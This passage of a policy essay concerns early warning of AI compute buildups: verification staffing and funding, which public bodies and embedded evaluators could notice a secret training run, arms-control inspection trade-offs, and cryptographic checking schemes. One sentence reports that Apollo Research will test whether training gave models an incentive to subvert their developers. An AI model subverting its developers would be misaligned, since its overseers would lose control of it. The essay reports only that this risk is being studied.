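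The Institute for Progress also proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to develop verification tools. No organisation currently has the job of making sure the tools are ready when governments want them. The consortium would fund research teams, run prize competitions and set up shared hardware for testing. Hardware costs are an obstacle for small teams. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions.

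People are scarce too. The institute says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, but the workshop covered a wider subject and took place alongside a large security conference, so many attendees probably do other work most of the time. An earlier workshop devoted to verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. On any of these counts, a single body that hired 50 verification engineers would employ a large part of the field.

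Spending on tools and staff now is well justified, because both take years to develop and would be useful under almost any agreement. But the plan for CAISI creates a conflict of interest, because the same agency would advise the AI companies, pay them for safety research and report on them to the government. An official who needs a company's cooperation on one project may hesitate to accuse it over another. A separate warning office with its own budget would reduce this conflict.

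The consortium has a similar difficulty abroad. The Institute for Progress concedes that American involvement might make other governments trust the tools less, but argues that speed matters more than international backing. Putting speed first is reasonable for monitoring American companies, but it may save little time for an agreement with China, because Chinese engineers would want to take the devices apart and test them before allowing them into a data centre.

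The plan would also bring together American intelligence staff who watch China's AI industry, so that they could warn senior officials of imminent risks. The team could start work without anyone's permission. But Baker and colleagues note that intelligence evidence is hard for outsiders to verify and so less useful for persuading other governments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomes the proposals because they would give governments more options as AI advances. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that CAISI's staff would be watching, so his support is a good sign that they would get access but weak evidence that the oversight would be strict.

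### Pay, clearance and conflicts of interest

The average of $457,000 per CAISI employee has to cover equipment, offices and computing as well as salary. A senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn more than that in pay and shares alone. AI companies will therefore usually outbid a monitoring body for the best-known model researchers. The body has a better chance of hiring imagery analysts, power engineers and lawyers, whose pay elsewhere is closer to what a government can offer.

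Borrowing staff from AI companies would bring in current knowledge, but an engineer who expects to return to a company has a reason to treat it leniently. Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest, because a warning about one company could move its share price and those of its rivals. Staff should therefore sell any shares they hold in AI and chip companies before they start. A waiting period before they can join a company they have inspected would also help, though it would make recruitment even harder.

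Countries can lend staff too, and those staff may be loyal to the country that lent them. UNMOVIC's predecessor borrowed inspectors from governments, but its use for espionage discredited that practice, so UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, which meant UNMOVIC didn't have to appeal for funds each year.

Background checks for access to top-secret material often take many months, so the body has to start them before it needs the staff. The United States and China will not clear each other's inspectors to see their secret intelligence, so analysts at an international body should be able to make their case from commercial images, company records and the body's own measurements, and use secret intelligence only as a hint about where to look.

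### Years without an alarm

A monitoring body may go for years without a real alarm, while its staff's skills fade and its equipment wears out. Each year, all of the CTBTO's reserve inspectors lose their "rostered" status until they pass two timed tests of whether they remember their training. In 2025 the organisation had to maintain or support more than 130 of its stations. It has extended the life of its major equipment to delay replacing it, but admits that it cannot do so indefinitely.

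Monitoring equipment for AI will probably become outdated faster than seismometers, which can record ground shocks for decades because the ground does not change. A sensor designed for an H100 may not fit the next generation of chips, so the monitoring body would have to budget for new sensors and baseline recordings every few years.

Analysts' skills should be easier to maintain than at the CTBTO, where few analysts will ever see a new nuclear test, because new AI data centres open all the time. An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and wait for the owner to publish the true figure, as Oracle did for Abilene. The body could track the accuracy of these estimates and retrain anyone whose errors grew. Inspectors don't get this kind of practice from ordinary events, so they would still need exercises with planted violations, preferably every year and on a much smaller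 scale than Namibia's.

Funding tends to weaken when nothing happens. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected only about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94–95% a year earlier. Its members then froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, which is a cut after inflation. Some repairs depend on donations. For example, money from Italy and the European Union helped restore data from two stations in Indonesia (CTBTO, 2025).

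The CTBTO keeps some support because its data has other uses. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and researchers use it to study whales and the climate. A compute monitor could similarly give grid operators early forecasts of demand from data centres. It could also help governments trace smuggled chips, though some members would welcome this much more than others.

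A fee on chips would be steadier than annual contributions. A budget as large as the CTBTO's, divided among the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, comes to:

$139.3 million ÷ 15 million = about $9 per H100-equivalent per year

That fee is trivial compared with the price of a chip. It would also fall as the world's stock of chips grew, unless the body needed more inspectors to keep up with the growth. However, a body funded by chip fees would gain financially from there being more chips, so its members should fix its budget in advance and return any surplus.

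## What existing bodies can see in late 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no organisation has the job of warning about AI compute buildups. A few public bodies might still learn of one through other work, such as regulating AI models. The table covers the main bodies.

| Body | What it may demand | When it learns of a large model | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP, documents, access to the model | Within two weeks of the developer passing the threshold or knowing that it will | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from Europe, and fines |
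| California's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries and incident reports from large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | About every three months, or within 15 days of an incident | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Incident reports, with most duties starting on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours of an incident | The state can seek penalties |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | When a developer invites it to test a model | It can publish results and advise ministers |
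| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing | Shortly before release, if the developer volunteers | It can advise the White House |

### The AI Office's two weeks

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the largest models under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass that threshold in just under three days. If its owner started the two-week notification period only then, the office would learn of the model on about day 17 of the 29-day run. A developer that follows the rules should notify the office sooner, because it knows how much compute it has set aside, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins.

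The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand a model's technical documentation, which must include its training compute, training time and energy use. If the documents are insufficient, it can test the model and ask for source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a model.

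These are the strongest powers that any public body has over frontier models, but they apply only to models that developers supply in Europe. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that trained a model only to speed up its own research, which is one of the more plausible routes to a decisive jump, could argue that it owed the office no notice. The office's powers over models cover documents and software, but do not include a right to enter a data centre and count the chips.

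### American reporting rules, past and present

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP must send the state a summary of each assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP.

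However, the summaries describe risks, and a company can write one without disclosing how it divides its chips. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. The example cluster could finish its run three times in three months. Incident reports arrive faster, but under the law they cover events such as a loss of control that injures someone, not buildups. The maximum penalty is less than OpenAI was spending every two days to search its own records after the Medicare breach. The law's most useful provision for early warning may be its protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers.

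The federal government once had a better view than any state has now. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones. Anyone who acquired a cluster with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP per second also had to report its location and size. In H100s, that is:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 100,000 chips

So the order's reporting threshold was almost exactly the size of the example cluster, and the duty to report applied whether or not training had begun. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule. The state laws did not restore the requirement to report clusters.

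Two bills in Congress would restore part of that view. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, which would be close to a capability trigger. Neither bill is law, and Fist and colleagues find that companies do not have to disclose the vast majority of the information outsiders would need about automated AI research.

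### Institutes that wait for an invitation

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models with their developers' agreement, which no law obliges them to give. In mid-October the blogger thezvi noted that the institute had regained access, so it must have lost it for a time. Voluntary access could easily lapse when a company has the most to hide.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's. In early November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.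 In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there.

Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more money and attention. Closer access to the president could well speed up a decision after a warning. But other governments would learn nothing from a report if the White House kept it private.

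The center also takes part in a voluntary testing scheme that began with an executive order in June 2026. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration completed the scheme's framework in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) it had not released the text.

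The scheme starts too late to give early warning. Developers submit a model after training it, and may never submit one they plan to use only internally. A model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify for the 30-day review.

### What the companies promised and what they have granted

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which they pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

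Anthropic has started to keep its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic considers information about its compute too commercially sensitive to publish, and instead offers evaluators deep access to its information. METR's team is therefore probably the outside group best placed to notice a large shift of chips at a leading developer. But its job is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, and neither organisation has announced any duty to tell a government about such a shift.

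OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. None of the claims concerns how much compute OpenAI uses or what it is used for.

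The access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that METR will do less than it had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these restrictions come from OpenAI's and Apollo's own announcements. OpenAI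 replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

If an employee told Apollo about a secret training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. But Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. Like North Korea's refusal in 1993, this would at least show outsiders where to ask next. However, a warning first published in an assessment could easily come after the run has finished.

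### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In late September the American and Chinese governments announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree in substance, although the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

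Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the incident channel as something the talks aimed to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety. Bessent later said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel is in use.

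Even a working channel would carry only what a government chose to send. A state secretly gathering compute would be unlikely to report itself, and the September announcements do not define what counts as an incident. The channel could still save time, because a government that saw something odd in a satellite image could ask about it the same day, without first working out whom to contact. That would match the request for clarification, the first step on the ladder of triggers, except that the other side would have no deadline to answer.

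### Locating chips abroad

The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package. The bill is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

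The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to require the checks (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The department could choose between several methods, including periodic audits of the sites where the chips are. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the fair objection that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners can prepare for an inspection they expect. Another permitted method is a signal that each chip sends when it goes online. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes this method as the hardest to evade.

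There is less dispute than there was about whether the technology works. In March a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has now announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. Some of the tracking may therefore start before the law requires it.

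A chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for. The bill would also leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips that Huawei makes.

A separate Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, does depend on how companies use chips. It requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that an operator can also need a licence before using its existing chips to supply those companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

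Few other rules anywhere impose a duty when existing chips are redirected. The duty depends on who the customer is, though, so a Chinese customer that switched from inference to training in the same data centre would apparently need no new licence. The rule may still lead to better records of the kind a monitoring body would want. Mondaq (2026) advises data-centre operators to find out which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because American export law can make operators liable for their tenants' chips.

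### Three buildups and who would notice

In the first case, an American company openly builds a cluster of 100,000 H100s and trains a model on it with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI and other public observers would probably have followed the construction. If the company meant to sell the model in Europe, the AI Office would hear of the run by about day 17 of training. California would receive the company's next risk summary within about three months. No federal law would require the company to report the run to the federal government, so the AI Office might well learn of it before the White House did.

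The AI Office could then ask questions and threaten the company's European sales. It could not stop a training run in Texas, and it would have to keep the company's trade secrets confidential. Several people would know about this buildup early, but none of them would have to warn another government.

In the second case, a company with 200,000 H100s moves half of them from serving customers to training, as in the earlier example. Construction watchers would see no change. The AI Office would still receive notice of a model meant for the European market, but possibly not of one meant only for internal research. If the company made the switch the day after sending California a summary, the 29-day run would end two months before the next summary was due, and that summary might not mention chips. The company could also avoid the thresholds unintentionally, because they count the compute that goes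 into training a model, and 100,000 chips running AI agents that write research code might never add to that total.

METR's team might notice such a switch at Anthropic. At OpenAI, an assessor would have to come across it while studying something else or hear of it from an approved employee. Otherwise, only the company's own staff would know, and any warning would depend on one of them deciding to speak.

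The third case is an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, built from Huawei chips in a country that accepts no outside monitoring. A developer that supplied no models abroad would have nothing to report to the EU or California. The British and American institutes would not be invited in. The Chip Security Act would not cover the chips, and the incident channel would help only after somebody had a reason to ask.

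That leaves national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence methods. An intelligence agency could plausibly find a site this large, and so could public researchers if they had a lead on where to look. But the agency would report to its own government, which could keep the discovery to itself. If the owner split the chips among sites of less than 10 MW, quite possibly nobody would notice.

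### How close each body comes

For compute buildups, no existing body has all four elements of a pre-committed body.

| Body | Mandate | Staff | Access rights | Triggers that oblige it to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Models supplied in Europe | In place | Documents and models, but not data centres | Almost none |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risks and incidents | No inspectors | Written reports only | None for compute |
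| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research | In place | By invitation | None |
| CAISSI | Testing and standards | Small budget, no permanent director in November | By invitation | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Risks from one company's models | Small teams | As far as the company agrees | None for compute |
| US–China incident channel | Incidents, which neither side has defined | None announced | None | None |
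| Commerce Department, if the Chip Security Act passes | Location of exported chips | Existing export-control staff | Location data or site audits | None for compute |

Of the existing bodies, the AI Office comes closest to an early-warning monitor. Its biggest gap is the lack of a full trigger, because passing 10^25 FLOP requires the developer to act but requires little of the office. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, but nearly everything else is discretionary.

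The office could probably fix part of this without a new law. It could announce that it will respond to every notification within five days with the same written questions about the number of chips, the start date and the intended use. Getting access to data centres, or to models that a company never releases, would be much harder because either would almost certainly require legislation.

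## Access for inspectors and protection of secrets

A company or government that is hiding no chips may still want to keep inspectors out of its data centres, because inspectors who count chips can also learn how the owner trains its models, who its customers are and which buildings are used for military work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect of inspection is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons.

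### How much openness an agreement needs

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to build weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can always prove it is complying with such an agreement by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but that states refuse this openness because a rival could use what the inspectors learn in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They therefore consider the usual explanation for why rivals don't reach agreements, that each fears the other will cheat, to be incomplete.

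In simplified notation, let *t* be the chance that a monitor detects cheating in a given period. L is the lowest value of *t* that deters cheating. H is the highest value that the inspected state can safely allow, because beyond it the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

L ≤ H

If the rival's own satellites and spies already achieve L, the agreement doesn't need inspectors at all.

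L depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will comply if:

chance of losing the reward × reward ≥ chance of success × gain − cost of cheating

The reward is whatever the other side offers for compliance. A cheat loses it if the monitor detects the project, or if the project succeeds and becomes known. To take some invented numbers, suppose a secret project costs 1, has a 10% chance of success in each period and would bring a gain of 60, while the reward for complying is 10. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, so the chance of losing the reward has to be at least 50%. Success accounts for 10 points of that, and detection has to supply the rest:

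0.1 + 0.9 × t = 0.5, so L = 44%

If the project's chance of success rises to 15%, L rises to 76%. Faster AI progress would probably also raise L, since a cheat could reach a decisive jump sooner. Early warning takes more monitoring than deterrence does, so it may need a still higher *t*.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the condition fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

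In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was narrower. Inspectors watched a single production facility, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the risk acceptable.

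The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters, but it is harder to show that it was decisive each time. AMC Insights (2026) instead attributes the decline of verified agreements to a loss of mutual trust, and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Better equipment can help if the main obstacle is the exposure of secrets, but will help little if it is a lack of trust. The 1987 treaty offers some support for both explanations. The new sensor helped, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

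### Where AI data centres fit

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks analysis of an agreement to declare large training runs, draws on two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Low distinguishability raises L because inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration lowers H because looking closely exposes more unrelated secrets.

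| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: states agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Warships: states agreed limits and relied mainly on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states admitted inspectors | Biotechnology and cyber weapons: states have agreed little or no verification |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from most other industry and military activity, so inspectors who enter one learn little about anything else. Biotechnology is not separate in this way. In Daley's example, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets.

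How hard an AI data centre is to monitor depends on what the monitor wants to know. The approximate number of chips at a large site is fairly easy to establish from outside, but it is harder to tell whether they are training a model or serving customers. Even an inspector standing beside the racks could not see whether the model is meant for commercial or military use. In all three cases, commercial and military work are highly integrated, because a single cluster may handle commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

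The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and sees it instead as a general-purpose capability, more like an industrial base than an arsenal. This is a good objection to a cap on military AI, which would require inspectors to sort military uses from civilian ones. It is weaker against early warning, because the monitor only needs to know about large clusters and training runs, whatever their purpose. But early-warning inspectors would still be exposed to the same secrets as inspectors enforcing a cap.

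States can reduce the integration of military and commercial work by building AI data centres away from other sensitive sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that governments start doing this unilaterally. Moving a planned site costs much less than separating military from commercial work in a finished building, so this preparation, too, has to come before any alarm.

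### What an inspection could reveal

| What inspectors might see | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip stocks | How quickly the country could start a large training run, and what it lacks |
| Outages | How reliable its computing is, and which parts tend to fail |
| Start and end times of jobs | How often a company runs experiments, and when its next model is due |
| Code and algorithms | How to train a similar model with less compute |
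| Customer records | Private conversations, and which firms or agencies use the model |
| Guarded or separate areas | Which sites do military or intelligence work |

A chip count is out of date within months, but a better training method may be useful for years and could speed up a rival's AI development. An inspection that leaked such a method might therefore help cause the kind of surprise it was intended to reduce.

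Inspectors can also reveal weakness. If a government has boasted about its computing power and half its chips turn out to be idle or broken, rivals may press it harder. Britain's admirals worried in the 1930s that inspections would expose weakness in this way. Companies own most AI data centres, and because they have competitors of their own, they may be unwilling to let inspectors in even when their government is willing.

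### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), UNMOVIC's predecessor, searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. To be confident that Iraq had no secret programme, its inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide one. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam safe.

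The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam at the time. According to research cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. L was high because Iraq was skilled at hiding weapons, and H was low because openness could have led to Saddam's death.

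Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was still hiding weapons.

This complicates the lesson from North Korea, where a refusal to admit inspectors was enough to establish a breach. Baker and colleagues distinguish between treating a refusal as a procedural violation, which would have been correct in Iraq, and presuming that it conceals a substantive violation, which would have been wrong there. When a compute monitor automatically reports a refusal to its members, it should therefore say only that the state refused and what reason the state gave. The monitor should also offer the state another way to settle the question, such as a visit by inspectors from countries it trusts.

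Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. Other scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site, as an American-led team did after the invasion. But the regime had fallen by then, so it could no longer protect its secrets.

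In principle, an independent monitor avoids the trade-off between access and secrecy because it sees everything and tells its members only whether a state is complying. But both sides have to trust it. The inspected state may fear that a rival's spies will infiltrate the monitor, as happened with UNSCOM, and the rival may fear that the monitor will find a violation and not report it. Employing inspectors directly, as UNMOVIC did, reduces both risks without eliminating them.

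### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and they could also use those visits to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

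An invented example suggests how little technical difference there was between the two figures. Suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random:

3 ÷ 70 = 4% chance of visiting the test site

7 ÷ 70 = 10% chance of visiting the test site

Real inspectors would have done better than this by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of inspections would have given them anything close to certainty. Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either figure from seismic data. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the dispute over numbers may not have been why the talks failed.

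Later that year, the two countries signed a treaty limited to tests they could check from outside each other's territory, which excluded underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

Better instruments can make such bargaining easier. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had improved enough for each side to monitor the other's missiles without entering its territory. If the founders of a compute monitor cannot agree on a yearly number of inspections, they could likewise begin with satellite images and chip records. Inspectors would not have to enter any doubtful sites that these clear up.

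### Four kinds of access

| Design | What it shows | What it leaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Location, construction and approximate power | Little beyond what a rival's satellites already see | Says little about how the chips are used |
| Managed access | Number and type of chips, and answers to specific questions | Layout, equipment and whatever staff let slip | The owner can limit what inspectors see |
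| Resident inspectors | Changes from day to day | Outages, work schedules and the names of staff whom spies might recruit | Constant exposure for the owner |
| Automated checks | One agreed answer, such as whether every large run was declared | Only the answer, if the system works as intended | Nobody has built a complete system |

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and have inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not violate the convention.

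Random choice can achieve a lot with little exposure. Suppose a data hall has 2,000 racks and the owner says they all hold H100s, but a tenth of them actually hold a newer and faster chip. If inspectors open 20 racks of their own choosing, the chance that they find at least one of the newer chips is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Inspectors would have looked inside only 1% of the racks. Checking so few works because the owner cannot know which racks to prepare, and an inspector can see what type of chip a rack holds. The inspection would not show what the chips were doing a month earlier.

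Resident inspectors seem better suited to catching a company that switches its chips overnight from serving customers to training. But an inspector allowed to look only at the racks would probably notice less than a power meter can. To detect the change, the inspector would need the company's job logs, which contain many of its most valuable secrets.

The designs work best together. Remote observation and chip records can cover every site while revealing few secrets. Managed access can then be used where the records conflict, as in Daley's proposed agreement, so most sites would never be visited. Automated checks are most needed for verifying how the chips are being used, but that is also where the technology is least ready.

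### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues describe how such a check might work. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a set of data. Any change to the data would change the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. The process has five steps:

1. While the developer's chips run a job, trusted hardware calculates commitments to the code, data and settings, and the monitor receives only these strings.
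2. The developer later sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and guarded together.
3. The neutral data centre recalculates the strings. If they match, the developer has handed over the same data that it used in the job.
4. The neutral data centre runs the monitor's tests on the data. The monitor can keep these tests secret, so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
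5. Only the result leaves the building.

The first step could use the confidential-computing features that some leading AI chips already have, which protect data even while the chip is processing it. These features could be introduced quickly, but using them means trusting the company that made the chip. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government worried about hidden functions would have trouble ruling them out.

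The alternative is to put new devices on the network cables between chips. These devices can use older and simpler chips, which rival governments could manufacture together or test more easily. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some of these devices within months, but say the difficulty and cost of doing so on a large scale are unknown. They expect the whole system to take a few years of serious effort.

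Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can split training across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement would also have to cover. These assumptions make the design more credible, but they are not evidence that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. Harack and colleagues list that as a question for further research.

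The scheme also does not cover undeclared facilities, which would send no commitments. Harack and colleagues leave that problem to satellites and intelligence agencies.

Even a narrow answer can leak secrets if the monitor is free to choose its questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can distinguish between:

2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities

A monitor could learn the exact number of chips at any site with up to a million by asking 20 yes-or-no questions. It could first ask whether the site has more than 500,000, then, depending on the answer, whether it has more than 250,000 or 750,000, and keep halving the range. Both sides should therefore approve the questions in advance. But this conflicts with keeping the tests secret, because a developer cannot be sure what a test measures without seeing it. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to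 prove that a secret test does only what its owner claims, and accept that such proofs may never be perfect.

### Leaks from rerunning a job

A monitor can check a declared job by rerunning part of it. If the rerun uses the monitor's computer, the monitor can be sure which program ran, but the developer has to worry about the computer secretly recording the developer's code and data. Using the developer's computer keeps those secrets safe, but then the monitor cannot be sure which program ran.

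A slow connection to the outside would limit how much the monitor's computer could steal. Suppose that no more than 1,000 bits per second can leak out, and that the model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years

Stealing the model this way would be hopeless. But a ten-page description of a new training method might have only 30,000 characters, also of 8 bits each:

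240,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 240 seconds, or 4 minutes

The slow connection protects the model but not the ideas behind it, which a rival may want more. A customer's private conversation would take even less time to leak.

If the developer keeps control of the computer, the monitor could check how much data each job takes in without reading the data. A chip needs the finished model and at most a few megabytes of new text to answer a customer, but it needs terabytes of intermediate results to continue a large training run. If every job starts from the same fixed model and takes in only a few megabytes, the site is probably serving customers. It isn't yet clear whether this check would stop a developer from disguising training as a very large number of small jobs.

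An early-warning body needs less information than a regulator that has to decide whether a model is safe. It needs to know whether a large training run is under way, roughly how large it is and when it began. It would not have to examine the model's abilities or most of its code, at least until it found a discrepancy in the records.

### Harmless-looking data

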